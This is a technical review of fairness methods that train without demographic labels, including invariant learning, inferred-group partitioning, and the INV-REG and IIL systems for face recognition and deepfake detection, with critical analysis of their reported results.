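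Training with the dialect groups and training with the word-list groups both cut false positives on tweets with inoffensive mentions of minorities from 8.4% to 3.4%. On tweets in African-American English, the dialect groups cut false positives from 16.9% to 14.0%, but the word-list groups raised them to 19.6%. Chuang and colleagues report these figures as averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.2 points. In this case, invariance across one set of groups did not protect another and seems to have harmed it.

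The labels are another problem, because earlier work found that annotators are more likely to call comments involving some minorities toxic. Group sufficiency treats the recorded labels as correct, so a model can satisfy it perfectly and still reproduce the annotators' bias.

### Partial invariance

Sometimes a feature means different things in different groups, and discarding it makes predictions worse for everyone. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance*, give the example of identity-related language that is abusive when outsiders use it but not when members of the community do. They propose clustering similar groups and requiring invariance only within each cluster.

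Choraria and colleagues tested the idea on 24 simulated groups, each containing two overlapping classes whose positions shift gradually from group to group. With one cluster, their method is equivalent to IRM, and with 24 it trains a separate ERM classifier for each group. When neighbouring groups overlapped heavily, using more clusters lowered the average error but made error rates less equal across groups. In one setting, where neighbouring groups overlapped little and the classes were well separated, using more clusters improved both. The researchers link their fairness measure to group sufficiency, but it is the variance of the group losses, which V-REx controls, so the experiments don't show how clustering affects sufficiency.

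The follow-up, *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2023), gives a regression example that makes the stakes clear:

$$y = x_1 + c\,x_2 + \varepsilon, \qquad c = +1 \text{ or } -1 \text{ depending on the group}.$$

If $x_1$, $x_2$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ all have variance $\sigma^2$, IRM uses only $x_1$ and has a mean squared error of $2\sigma^2$. A model for the right cluster also uses $x_2$, which reduces the error to $\sigma^2$, but a model for the wrong cluster gives $x_2$ the wrong sign and has an error of $5\sigma^2$. Clustering therefore has a lower average error than IRM only if the system assigns people to the right cluster more than 75% of the time.

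On house prices, the follow-up trained models on homes built before 1970 and tested them on later ones. IRM had an error of 0.522 when trained on all the training decades and 0.427 when trained only on those from 1930 onwards. ERM trained on the same restricted data had an error of 0.431, so most of the gain came from using more relevant data. The follow-up did not test fairness. The 2021 paper says it is unclear how to form the clusters in real data or infer a person's cluster at test time, and inferring a person's cluster may mean inferring a protected attribute.

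### Inferred groups and protected groups

Anti-discrimination law protects named groups, such as women or members of a religion. An algorithm that searches for the worst partition isn't designed to find them. It may instead group together people with unusual jobs, mislabelled records or, as on CivilComments, examples with the same label. Hashimoto and colleagues call their own method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the minorities it implicitly protects may differ from the groups that have historically faced discrimination.

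One reply is that the groups need not match, since DRO bounds the loss of every group above a given size. This answers the objection for accuracy only where the bound is tight enough to be useful, and the bound is loosest for small minorities. EIIL has no such bound, and invariance across two inferred groups does not guarantee anything about a third.

One defense of ARL is that protected groups are often predictable from the rest of the data, so an adversary will tend to find them where the model performs poorly on them. ARL's weak result on COMPAS, where race was hard to predict, shows that this depends on the dataset. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) formalizes this dependence for a method that learns to sort people into groups and trains a classifier for each. It bounds the loss from not having the true demographic groups in terms of how much the learned groups' data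 differ from the true groups' data, which can't be measured without demographic labels.

Named groups are hard to list completely. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) points out that combining religion, race, country of origin and sexual orientation can produce more than a thousand categories, with no clear place to stop. A search could reveal a combination that a model serves badly and that no one had thought to list. But *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, warns that requiring similar results across very many subgroups can significantly reduce performance.

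Where demographic labels exist, developers can run the worst-case search over named groups. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) does this in every training batch. Among patients who have the disease, it finds the demographic subgroup with the lowest average predicted probability, and among those who do not, the subgroup with the highest. It then penalises the model for scoring the first subgroup lower than the others and the second higher. The method explicitly targets equalised odds, which an invariance penalty on demographic groups would not deliver.

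*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) warns that predicting a missing sensitive attribute assigns a label to people who never disclosed it, and the wrong label to some of them. The paper argues that prediction is acceptable only where an operator already holds the attribute lawfully or is auditing its own system, and it notes that the law may prohibit the inference however accurate it is.

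Inferred groups are easier to defend as a way of finding failures than as a definition of fairness. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) used an unsupervised bias detection tool for this purpose. Someone with the relevant records then has to check whether a disparity found this way affects a protected group. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that without demographic data it is hard to tell whether ARL has worked, and the same is true of EIIL. A developer who trains without demographic labels therefore still needs some for testing, ideally from people who have agreed to provide them.

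## Face recognition and deepfake detection

A deepfake is an image or video of a face that AI has generated or altered, and a deepfake detector is a classifier that labels faces real or fake. A missed fake harms the person it impersonates and the people it deceives. After a false positive, where the detector flags a genuine face as fake, a platform may remove the person's real video, or an automated identity check may lock them out of a bank account.

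These errors are more common for some groups than for others. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, cite a 2021 study by Trinh and Liu in which one detector wrongly flagged 14.0% of real faces of women as fake, compared with 7.7% of those of men. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FairReL*, found that a standard detector flagged real faces of Black women as fake more than three times as often as real faces of White men.

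Two published systems use adversarial partitioning to reduce gaps like these. INV-REG does this for face recognition without demographic labels. Intersectional Invariant Learning (IIL) does it for deepfake detection and uses demographic labels.

### INV-REG: dividing people into groups

A face recognition system decides whether two photographs show the same person. During training, its network learns to match each photograph to one of many known people, called identities. In use, the system compares photographs of people who were not in the training data, so the network's features have to work for new faces.

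*Invariant Feature Regularization for Fair Face Recognition* (Ma, Yue and colleagues, 2023) trained a network on 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 celebrities, about two thirds of them Caucasian (the dataset's term) and 70% of them men. Each non-Caucasian celebrity tends to have the same hairstyle across photographs, so a network can tell these celebrities apart by their hair. This fails on people outside the dataset who have changed their hairstyle. Hairstyle is a weaker cue for Caucasian celebrities, whose photographs vary more.

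INV-REG follows the design of IP-IRM, which collects two-way partitions and trains on all of them. It differs by assigning whole identities, rather than single images, to groups:

1. Train the network for one epoch in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze it and give each identity $y$ a probability $p_{y,k}$ of belonging to group $k$, starting from random values.
3. Adjust the probabilities by gradient ascent on the V-REx objective, $L_1 + L_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(L_1, L_2)$.
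4. Turn the result into a hard partition by putting each identity in the group where its probability exceeds 0.5.
5. Add the partition to the collection $\mathcal P$, train the network on every partition in it, and go back to step 2.

The loss $L_k$ in the search measures how well the frozen features $\Phi$ keep people apart:

$$L_k = \sum_{x} p_{y(x),k} \sum_{x^+} -\log \frac{e^{\Phi(x)^\top \Phi(x^+)}}{\sum_{x^* \neq x} e^{\Phi(x)^\top \Phi(x^*)}}.$$

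Here $y(x)$ is the person in photograph $x$, $x^+$ runs over the other photographs of that person, and $x^*$ runs over all the other photographs. The loss is low when photographs of the same person have similar features and photographs of different people do not. The formula defines each $L_k$ as a sum, but the search works as intended only if $L_k$ is an average over its group. With sums, putting everyone in one group would give the largest variance.

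The feature step uses IRMv1 in place of V-REx:

$$\min_{\Phi, f}\ \sum_{q \in \mathcal P} \sum_{k=1}^{2} \Big[ L^{\text{cls}}_{q,k} + \lambda \big\| \nabla_{w\mid w=1} L^{\text{cls}}_{q,k} \big\|^2 \Big].$$

$L^{\text{cls}}_{q,k}$ is the loss of the classifier $f$ on group $k$ of partition $q$. Ma and colleagues took this loss from the existing methods ArcFace, which forces a minimum angle between the features of different people, and CIFP, which also puts more weight on hard examples.

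Assigning whole identities to groups limits the reversal seen in the 10,000-image example, because the search cannot split one person's photographs into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong. The search can still put people who are hard to recognise in one group and those who are easy to recognise in the other.

The design also makes the group depend entirely on the training label, which is a serious flaw when there are only two labels. This is probably less harmful in face recognition, because a deployed system only has to decide whether two photographs match, and both groups contain matching and non-matching pairs.

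### Results for each demographic group

The main test was MFR, a set of 1.6 million photographs of 242,000 people who are not celebrities. The table shows the percentage of matching pairs that each system recognised at a fixed, low rate of false matches, using a ResNet-100 network:

| Method | African | Caucasian | South Asian | East Asian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 79.12 | 87.18 | 85.50 | 55.81 | 76.90 |
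| ArcFace with INV-REG | 81.76 | 89.16 | 87.64 | 59.20 | 79.44 |
| CIFP | 82.55 | 89.40 | 88.77 | 60.58 | 80.32 |
| CIFP with INV-REG | 83.70 | 90.04 | 89.01 | 61.91 | 81.17 |

INV-REG improved accuracy for every group with both losses but barely narrowed the gap between groups. With ArcFace, the difference between Caucasian and East Asian faces fell only from 31.4 to 30.0 points. CIFP alone, which reweights individual examples and uses no groups, did better than ArcFace with INV-REG.

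The gender results are similar. On CelebA, at the stricter of two settings, INV-REG raised accuracy from 90.86% to 91.66% for women and from 96.35% to 96.61% for men.

Ma and colleagues tested whether the search adds anything by replacing the learned partitions with partitions by race and gender, predicted by pretrained attribute classifiers. With a ResNet-50 and ArcFace, average accuracy on MFR was 73.43% without partitions, 74.84% with race and gender partitions, and 75.03% with learned partitions. Most of the gain therefore comes from training for invariance across sensible groups, and the main advantage of the search is that it achieves about the same gain without labels. Unlike the CaaM paper, Ma and colleagues did not compare learned partitions with random ones.

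The learned partitions resemble demographic groups. The first separates women from men. The second puts Caucasian and South Asian men together, and the third may reflect hair texture.

INV-REG also gives some evidence on whether repeating the search helps. With CIFP and a ResNet-50, average accuracy was 75.57% with no partition, 76.75% with one, 77.19% with three and 76.82% with four. One partition gave almost three quarters of the gain from three. Keeping old partitions also helped. In the ArcFace version, accuracy was 75.03% when training on all partitions and 74.39% when training on only the newest. The choice of penalty mattered less, since using V-REx instead of IRMv1 in the feature step lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points.

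### The AI-Face benchmark

IIL's main results come from AI-Face, a dataset and benchmark by Lin, Santosh and colleagues (2024). It contains 400,885 real faces and 1,245,660 fake ones made with 37 methods, including face swaps, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models.

Algorithms produced most of the demographic labels. One estimates skin tone by finding the dominant colour of the skin pixels and matching it to the ten-step Monk scale. Two trained classifiers predict gender and age. On random samples of images from two of the source datasets, the gender labels matched the majority view of three human annotators 91% and 92% of the time. The check did not cover skin tone. Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection*, call the scale Fitzpatrick, which is a different scale with six skin types.

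Combining two genders with light, medium and dark skin gives six demographic groups of very unequal size. The training set has about 485,000 images of women with medium skin and about 4,600 of men with light skin.

Ezeakunne and colleagues mainly target one of the benchmark's five fairness measures, the max equalised odds gap (FMEO). FMEO is the larger of two gaps between the highest and lowest group, one in the false-positive rate and one in the true-positive rate (the share of fakes that the detector catches). A detector with an FMEO of zero satisfies equalised odds.

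### How IIL trains a detector

IIL adapts the INV-REG loop to a detector with two outputs, real and fake. Its starting point is the six annotated groups, so it does not discover groups in unlabelled data. It searches for the most revealing way to merge the groups it already has. Algorithm 1 in the paper works as follows:

1. **Warm-up.** Train the detector, an Xception network, for one epoch with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and two parity losses.
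2. **Balanced batch.** Draw 32 images so that each of the six groups is equally likely to appear.
3. **Partition step.** Freeze the detector and create a 6-by-6 matrix of small random numbers, with a row for each annotated group and a column for each new group. Take one step of gradient ascent on the V-REx objective, then assign each annotated group to the column with its largest entry.
4. **Feature step.** Update the detector on the new groups, using IRMv1 and the two parity losses. Return to step 2 with a new batch and a new random matrix.

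The feature step minimises

$$\mathcal L = L_{\text{BCE}} + \lambda\,\big(L_{\text{DP}} + L_{\text{IRM}} + L_{\text{FPR}}\big), \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

$L_{\text{BCE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss. For each annotated group, $L_{\text{DP}}$ takes the average predicted probability of being fake and penalises the difference between the highest and lowest group. $L_{\text{FPR}}$ does the same for real images only, so it targets false positives. The invariance term is

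$$L_{\text{IRM}} = \sum_{k=1}^{6} L_k + 0.07 \sum_{k=1}^{6} \big\| \nabla_{w\mid w=1} L_k \big\|^2,$$

where $L_k$ is the cross-entropy in new group $k$.

Merging groups can increase the variance of the loss across groups. If five groups each have a loss of 0.2 and a sixth has 0.5, the variance across the six losses is 0.0125. Merging the five gives two groups with losses of 0.2 and 0.5, and the variance rises to 0.0225.

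Balanced sampling repeats images from the smallest groups many times. Each epoch draws 300,000 images, of which about 50,000 should show men with light skin. The training set contains only 4,600 such images, so each one appears about 11 times per epoch.

The parity losses are also noisy. A batch of 32 has about five images per group, and about a quarter of all AI-Face images are real. If that share holds in every group, a given group has no real images in roughly one batch in four.

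### Results on AI-Face

Ezeakunne and colleagues compared IIL with ten detectors from the benchmark on 329,309 test images. The strongest of them on the six-group FMEO was PG-FDD, which learns separate features for demographics and for signs of forgery and adds a fairness loss. The table also includes UnivFD, a detector in the AI-Face benchmark that the IIL paper leaves out. AUC here measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images. All values are percentages:

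| Measure | Xception | PG-FDD | UnivFD | IIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 98.58 | 99.17 | 98.19 | 99.42 |
| False-positive rate | 12.96 | 10.97 | 18.55 | 2.39 |
| Equal error rate | 5.15 | 4.96 | 7.63 | 1.57 |
| FMEO, six groups | 10.51 | 9.58 | 6.12 | 1.46 |
| FMEO, skin tone | 8.84 | 6.47 | 2.58 | 0.73 |
| FMEO, gender | 3.98 | 3.19 | 4.50 | 0.57 |
| FMEO, age | 27.88 | 14.80 | 5.44 | 1.13 |

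These are large improvements, and IIL is best on 17 of the 21 measures in the paper. The equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where the false positive rate equals the rate of missed fakes) fell by about two thirds, so a better-placed decision threshold cannot be the only reason false positives fell.

Ezeakunne and colleagues report that IIL improves the six-group FMEO 6.5 times over PG-FDD, the next-best detector in their comparison, from 9.58% to 1.46%. They describe their baselines as all the detectors in the benchmark, but they omit two of its 12, UnivFD (6.12%) and ViT-B/16 (9.38%), which both do better than PG-FDD on this measure. The improvement over UnivFD is about 4.2 times. IIL still leads on the same 17 measures when the two omitted detectors are included.

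IIL's gap between groups is also smaller partly because it makes fewer errors. Its false-positive rate is at most 3.4% in any group and varies by 1.5 points, so the worst-off group has about 1.8 times the rate of the best-off one. For EfficientNet-B4, another baseline, the highest rate is 33.0% and the range is 24.1 points, a ratio of about 3.7. IIL therefore cuts the absolute gap by a factor of 16 but only roughly halves the ratio.

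The papers give conflicting accounts of which skin tones detectors favor. In the IIL paper's chart, the baselines most often flag real faces with dark skin as fake. Lin, Santosh and colleagues write that detectors more often misclassify faces with lighter skin, but the caption of their chart gives women with light skin the lowest false-positive rate.

Three of the four measures on which IIL does not lead are demographic parity gaps. Ezeakunne and colleagues attribute IIL's high parity gap for age to the uneven mix of ages across the six groups. A simpler reason is that, as with the toxic comments, the share of positive labels differs between groups, so even a perfect detector would show a gap. IIL's parity gap across the six groups is 13.8 points and its error rates are very low, so the share of fakes must differ by roughly 14 points. The parity loss $L_{\text{DP}}$ therefore conflicts with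 accuracy on this dataset.

### How the final model was chosen

Ezeakunne and colleagues trained for 15 epochs and kept the model from epoch 13 because it had the lowest fairness score,

$$S = 2\,\text{FMEO}_{\text{six groups}} + 2\,\text{FMEO}_{\text{skin}} + \text{FMEO}_{\text{gender}} + \text{FMEO}_{\text{age}}.$$

The chosen model's reported score is 6.09. The same formula applied to IIL's published test results also gives 6.09, so the model appears to have been chosen by its performance on the test set. This makes the reported gaps somewhat too favourable, but it can't explain most of the improvement, because epoch 14 scored 6.35 and PG-FDD scores about 50.

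The 1.46% figure is also imprecise because of sampling error. If the test set has the same mix as the training set, it contains only about 280 real photographs of light-skinned men. At a false-positive rate of 3%, the standard error for that group is about one percentage point.

### What the partition step adds

An ablation on a smaller scale, with 50,000 training images and 20,000 held-out ones, adds the components one at a time:

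| Training method | False-positive rate | FMEO, six groups | FMEO, skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 12.18% | 17.18% | 6.58% |
| With balanced sampling | 12.74% | 14.32% | 5.63% |
| With balanced sampling and parity losses | 100% | – | – |
| Full IIL, learned groups | 9.15% | 6.49% | 1.98% |
| Full IIL, six groups kept fixed | 9.68% | 6.97% | 3.39% |

The six-group FMEO is 0.48 points lower with learned groups than with fixed ones, while the rest of the method lowers it by more than 10 points. The paper reports no spread over repeated runs for this comparison. If the held-out images have the usual mix, they include only about 17 real photographs of men with light skin, so one extra false positive would change that group's false positive rate by about 6 points. A difference of 0.48 is too small to show that learned groups are better.

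These figures are unstable across hyperparameters (settings that training does not learn). Ezeakunne and colleagues tried 40 combinations of the two invariance weights on 20,000 images. With the IRMv1 weight at 0.07, the six-group FMEO was 10.89% at a V-REx weight of 5, 25.00% at 4 and 86.28% at 2. The V-REx weight affects only the partition step.

The algorithm's design also makes it doubtful that IIL learns useful groups. IIL resets the matrix to random numbers for every batch and updates it once. If a softmax turns each row into probabilities, as in INV-REG, every annotated group starts out spread almost evenly over the six columns. The six losses are then nearly equal, so the gradient of their variance is close to zero.

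Algorithm 1 uses the same symbol for the learning rates of the matrix and the detector, and the only value the paper gives is 0.00001. A step that small would almost always leave the random assignment unchanged. Six groups assigned at random to six columns occupy about four of them on average, so IIL may in effect be merging groups at random in each batch.

A larger step size would change this conclusion. Random merging might also be useful because it exposes the detector to many different groupings, but the ablation has no version with deliberately random groups, which would settle the question. An easier way to find the worst partition would be to check all 203 ways of merging the six groups for each batch, using six stored losses.

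The strongest evidence for the invariance terms is in the third row of the ablation. Without them, the detector labelled every image fake at both the small and the full training scale. Ezeakunne and colleagues conclude that the invariance terms are necessary to stabilise the parity losses.

The formulas suggest a different explanation. $L_{\text{IRM}}$ contains the cross-entropy of each new group as well as the gradient penalty, so including it introduces as many as six more classification losses and makes the parity losses relatively much weaker. The penalty itself is small, since a gradient of 0.3 in one group adds only 0.0063 to the loss.

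The collapse fits this explanation. The collapsed detector still ranked fakes above real images well, with an AUC of 93.94%, but all its scores were above the threshold. A detector can shrink the parity losses by giving every image nearly the same score, and with three fakes for every real image, the best constant score is about 0.75. A heavier weight on ordinary cross-entropy might prevent the collapse without any invariance penalty. The ablation tests neither this nor a smaller weight on the parity losses.

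The warm-up is puzzling for the same reason. It uses the losses that led to a collapse in every epoch of the ablation, so either the detector recovers once the later terms are added or the warm-up gives the parity losses a smaller weight.

### Do the features still reveal the group?

Ezeakunne and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the demographic group from each detector's features, using 4,713 images spread evenly over the six groups. Higher accuracy means that the features carry more information about the group:

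| Features | Six groups | Skin tone | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the most common group | 17.0% | 33.9% | 50.7% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 55.1% | 75.6% | 71.7% |
| IIL | 41.1% | 60.1% | 66.3% |
| DAG-FDD | 37.7% | 62.9% | 61.5% |
| PG-FDD | 22.1% | 41.9% | 54.4% |

Decoding the group from IIL's features works more than twice as well as guessing. The figures show that the six groups and gender are easier to decode from IIL than from DAG-FDD, a detector that trains without demographic labels, while skin tone is slightly harder. The main text, however, describes the group as "moderately harder" to decode from IIL.

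The result is compatible with IIL satisfying the invariance rule, which allows features to be more common in some groups than in others. Ma and colleagues similarly argue about INV-REG that demographic features help to tell people apart but become a problem when a model relies on them too much. The IIL paper does not report a direct test, which would check whether the share of fakes at each score is the same in every group.

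The paper's conclusion says that IIL is meant to learn a representation free of skin-texture cues, but a linear classifier still recovers skin tone from that representation 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.9% for guessing. Elsewhere, the paper more accurately credits the gains to equalising the classifier's losses across groups and says that demographic information remains.

The other evidence about texture comes from heat maps of the image regions that influence each detector. The baselines respond to large areas of skin, while IIL responds mainly to the mouth and nose. The published figure shows only one image per group for each class, but Ezeakunne and colleagues report that the pattern recurs in other samples. Even if it does, IIL could still be picking up skin texture around the mouth.

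### Testing on data from other sources

The IIL paper also reports results on four deepfake datasets: Celeb-DF, DFD, DFDC and FaceForensics++ (FF++). AI-Face draws on all four, so IIL had already trained on other images from each. Ezeakunne and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not test IIL on new domains.

IIL had the highest AUC on each dataset, between 95.6% and 98.9%, and the lowest FMEO. Its FMEO was still much higher than on AI-Face as a whole, ranging from 5.6% on DFD to 24.1% on FF++. On FF++, IIL also flagged 13.1% of real faces as fake, compared with 2.7% for PG-FDD.

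Detectors can score much higher when their training and test data share sources. PG-FDD has an AUC of 78.8% on DFDC in the IIL paper, where its training data included DFDC. Lu and colleagues trained the same method only on FF++, and its AUC on DFDC was 63.7%. On Celeb-DF, the AUCs were 93.6% and 75.4%, respectively. The test images may differ between the papers, but gaps of 15 and 18 points suggest that IIL's results would also fall on unfamiliar sources.

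Lin, Santosh and colleagues tested their 12 detectors on three suitable datasets that are not part of AI-Face. On one of them, DF-Platter, PG-FDD's AUC fell from 99.2% to 85.3%. The IIL paper does not use any of the three datasets.

### Earlier invariance methods for deepfakes

Ezeakunne and colleagues describe IIL as, to their knowledge, the first use of invariant learning for deepfake detection. But they also cite Yin and colleagues (2024), who used invariant risk minimisation to help deepfake detectors generalise to new domains. Yin and colleagues did not address demographic fairness, so the claim would fit better if it were limited to fair deepfake detection.

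An earlier paper, *Identifying Invariant Texture Violation for Robust Deepfake Detection* (2020), proposed a network that learns disturbances in facial texture that stay the same across datasets, and proved that they can be identified from the data under its assumptions. Detectors' poor performance on more realistic fakes motivated the work, with AUC falling from 0.955 on FF++ to 0.655 on Celeb-DF. The paper used texture as the invariant feature, whereas IIL treats skin texture as spurious. Both can be right, since a forgery may disturb the texture in ways that do not depend on skin tone.

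Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Invariant Subspace Learning for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, make a detector invariant without dividing the data into groups. They first found that altering only the background of images lowered a detector's AUC from 0.98 to 0.73. They therefore alter the colour, contrast or sharpness of either the centre of an image or its surroundings, and train the detector to extract the same features from the original and the altered copy. This approach needs no demographic labels, but it protects only against the kinds of change that the researchers simulated.

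### Other fair detectors

Most fair deepfake detectors do not search for a partition. They either use annotated groups or protect hidden ones by focusing on hard examples:

| Method | Groups in training | How it reduces the gap |
|---|---|---|
| DAG-FDD | None | Minimises the loss on the worst share of examples |
| DAW-FDD | Annotated | Does the same across and within groups |
| DAID | Annotated | Reweights groups and aligns their features |
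| FairReL | Annotated | Aligns groups in selected parts of the network |
| FF-Discover | Clusters of similar faces | Sets a threshold for each cluster |
| IIL | Annotated, then merged | Invariance penalty and parity losses |

*Improving Fairness in Deepfake Detection* (2023) introduces DAG-FDD and DAW-FDD. DAG-FDD works much like the distributionally robust optimisation of Hashimoto and colleagues. Brown and Russell compared methods on OpenForensics, a large set of real and forged faces, and found that DAG-FDD did as well as methods that use demographic labels. With an Xception network, its worst-group accuracy was 95.2%, against 94.9% for DAW-FDD, 94.7% for DAID and 94.5% for PG-FDD.

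*Fair Deepfake Detectors Can Generalize* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents DAID, a method that gives rare groups more weight and trains the network to produce similar features for images with the same label, whatever the person's group. Cheng and colleagues argue that fairness itself makes detectors generalise better. They trained detectors with and without group reweighting and, after adjusting for demographic mix and network type, found that reweighting raised the AUC on new data by 2.35 points. This is good evidence that reweighting helps, but weaker evidence that fairness is the reason, because reweighting could also improve generalisation directly by making the training data more varied.

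*Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions* (2025) separates the parts of a network that are sensitive to demographics and aligns the predictions for different groups. On DFDC, it reduced a measure of the difference in false-positive rates across combined gender and race groups from 39.2 to 20.7 and raised AUC from 92.4% to 93.9%. DAG-FDD scored 27.4 on the same fairness measure.

FairReL fine-tunes only a small part of a large pretrained vision model. Lu and colleagues found that most of the differences between groups arise in that part, so they align the group averages there, separately for real and fake images. Trained only on FF++, FairReL had an AUC of 80.6% on Celeb-DF, 86.1% on DFD and 66.3% on DFDC. Of the nine methods compared, it also had the smallest gaps between groups on all three datasets.

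In ablations, replacing FairReL's alignment with domain-adversarial training barely narrowed the gaps and lowered the AUC. Aligning the groups without separating real from fake images cut the AUC on Celeb-DF from 80.6% to 77.3%. Both results fit the earlier argument that matching features without regard to the label removes useful information.

FF-Discover, one of three methods by Brown and Russell, is closer to the original aim of inferring groups without labels. It clusters faces by the features of a pretrained face recognition network, then picks a decision threshold for each cluster to maximize performance on the worst cluster, without retraining the detector.

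With an Xception network on OpenForensics, FF-Discover lowered accuracy for all 14 demographic groups, and worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 92.6%. On a type of forgery absent from training, it raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 48.0%, but overall accuracy was only 53.2%, so the detector was barely usable. A second method, which trains a small network on the same face features to correct the detector's scores, reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% on OpenForensics.

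A more balanced training set can also remove much of the gap between groups. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FairTalking-Bench*, built a set of 26,676 videos of talking faces, balanced by race, gender and age, and trained detectors on balanced and unbalanced samples of the same size. For one detector, TALL, balancing cut the FMEO from 22.2% to 11.1% and raised the AUC from 98.97% to 99.92%. This fits the IIL ablation, where balanced sampling alone narrowed the gap, though by less.

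The same benchmark shows that detectors go out of date quickly. Wu and colleagues tested 17 existing detectors on these videos without retraining them. Fifteen had an AUC below 72%, and the best reached 81%. IIL was not among them, and its training data contain still images and frames from older face-swap videos, so its low error rates on AI-Face are weak evidence of how it would handle the newest fakes.

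## Tests of when inferred partitions are reliable

Lin and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows that any method using only inputs and labels will fail on some datasets, but not how often this happens or whether a user would notice. Experiments that change the data in controlled steps partly answer these questions. Tuning also matters, because many methods that train without group labels still use those labels to choose their settings.

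### Changing the label noise on Coloured MNIST

Creager and colleagues reran EIIL on versions of Coloured MNIST in which they flipped different shares of the labels. Colour agrees with the training label 85% of the time on average at every noise level, whereas shape agrees less often as the noise grows. The noise therefore controls which feature predicts better in training:

| Label noise | Shape agrees with label | Result for EIIL |
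|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | Less than 80% | Matches or beats IRM with the supplied groups |
| 10% to 20% | 80% to 90% | Better than ERM, worse than IRM |
| Below 10% | More than 90% | Fails, while ERM does well |

Colour and shape predict the label equally well at 15% noise, in the middle of the intermediate range. EIIL's results change gradually around that point, probably because the reference model uses both features there.

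Creager and colleagues then replaced the ERM reference model with a hand-coded one that predicts from colour alone, and EIIL did well at every noise level. The partition step therefore works when the reference model relies on the spurious feature, and the failures at low noise come from the ERM reference model. Hand-coding the reference model doesn't solve the problem in practice, because it requires knowing which feature is spurious.

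The default noise level of 25% is well inside the favourable range, so EIIL's success on the standard benchmark is little evidence of how it performs on datasets where the invariant feature is the stronger predictor. For such cases, Creager and colleagues suggest using validation data with the kind of shift expected in use, and choosing a reference model whose accuracy drops sharply between training and validation.

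Even an accurate partition doesn't guarantee a good result. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* that EIIL's groups on Coloured MNIST agree with the real spurious groups for over 95% of the images. If the real groups are the images where colour matches the label and those where it doesn't, putting every image in one group would already give 85% agreement. Still, 95% agreement is enough to make the inferred groups very different. If the errors were spread evenly across all images, colour would match the label in 99% of one inferred group and 23% of the other.

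Test accuracy still depended heavily on the feature step. It was 58.5% with IRM, 68.2% with GroupDRO and 72.6% with Park and colleagues' method, which penalises the classifier for relying on directions in feature space that separate groups of the same class. The standard deviations of the last two were 7.0 and 5.5 points, so it is uncertain which is more accurate.

### Data that change over time

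Lin and colleagues tested ZIN on simulated data in which each example has a time between 0 and 1 as its auxiliary variable. The invariant feature agrees with the label at a constant rate of 80% or 90%. The spurious feature agrees with the label for 99.9% of examples in the first half of the period and for 70%, 80% or 90% in the second half.

The test uses four groups, in which the spurious feature agrees between 10% and 99.9% of the time. The table gives the lowest accuracy on any of them. Its first column is the spurious feature's lead over the invariant one in the pooled training data, in percentage points:

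| Lead of spurious feature | Invariant feature agrees | Spurious feature agrees, second half | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | IRM with true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 90% | 70% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 0 | 90% | 80% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| +5 | 80% | 70% | 25.8% | 49.2% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| +5 | 90% | 90% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| +10 | 80% | 80% | 15.1% | 56.4% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
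| +15 | 80% | 90% | 7.6% | 59.4% | 64.7% | 65.3% |

The results follow the same pattern as in the label-noise experiment, because ERM relies more on the spurious feature as that feature becomes more predictive relative to the invariant one. ERM then gets steadily worse and EIIL steadily better. When the invariant feature is more predictive, EIIL does 40 points worse than ERM.

In that setting, EIIL averaged 38.4% over the four test groups. A model that always predicted the label indicated by the spurious feature would average about 52%, and one that always predicted the opposite label would average about 48%. EIIL's model must therefore have sometimes predicted the opposite of what the invariant feature indicated, which is worse than ignoring that feature.

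ZIN's partition depends only on the time, so it cannot make the invariant feature look unstable. ZIN came within 0.7 points of IRM trained on the true groups in every setting. Both methods did worse when the two halves of the period were more alike, because the spurious feature then varied less between groups. HRM scored about 50% in every setting, which is no better than guessing.

### House prices, smiling faces and land cover

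Lin and colleagues also ran three experiments on real data. In the first, a model uses 17 variables to predict house prices, training on houses built between 1900 and 1950 and testing on those built later. The auxiliary variable is the year of construction. They normalised prices among houses built in the same year, which makes the year less informative about the price and so helps it meet ZIN's conditions.

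| Method | Error on training houses | Average test error | Worst test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.114 | 0.476 | 0.670 |
| IRM, with five ten-year groups | 0.133 | 0.446 | 0.682 |
| EIIL | 0.684 | 0.963 | 1.391 |
| HRM | 0.347 | 0.462 | 0.572 |
| ZIN | 0.228 | 0.334 | 0.482 |

EIIL's error was six times that of ERM even on the training houses. Its search splits houses by the sign of $(f_i - y_i)f_i$, where $f_i$ is the predicted price and $y_i$ the true one. One group contains houses whose predictions are too extreme, and the other contains houses whose predictions are not extreme enough. Houses with the same features then have systematically different prices in the two groups, so almost any useful feature looks unstable. This probably explains the failure, although the experiment doesn't test it.

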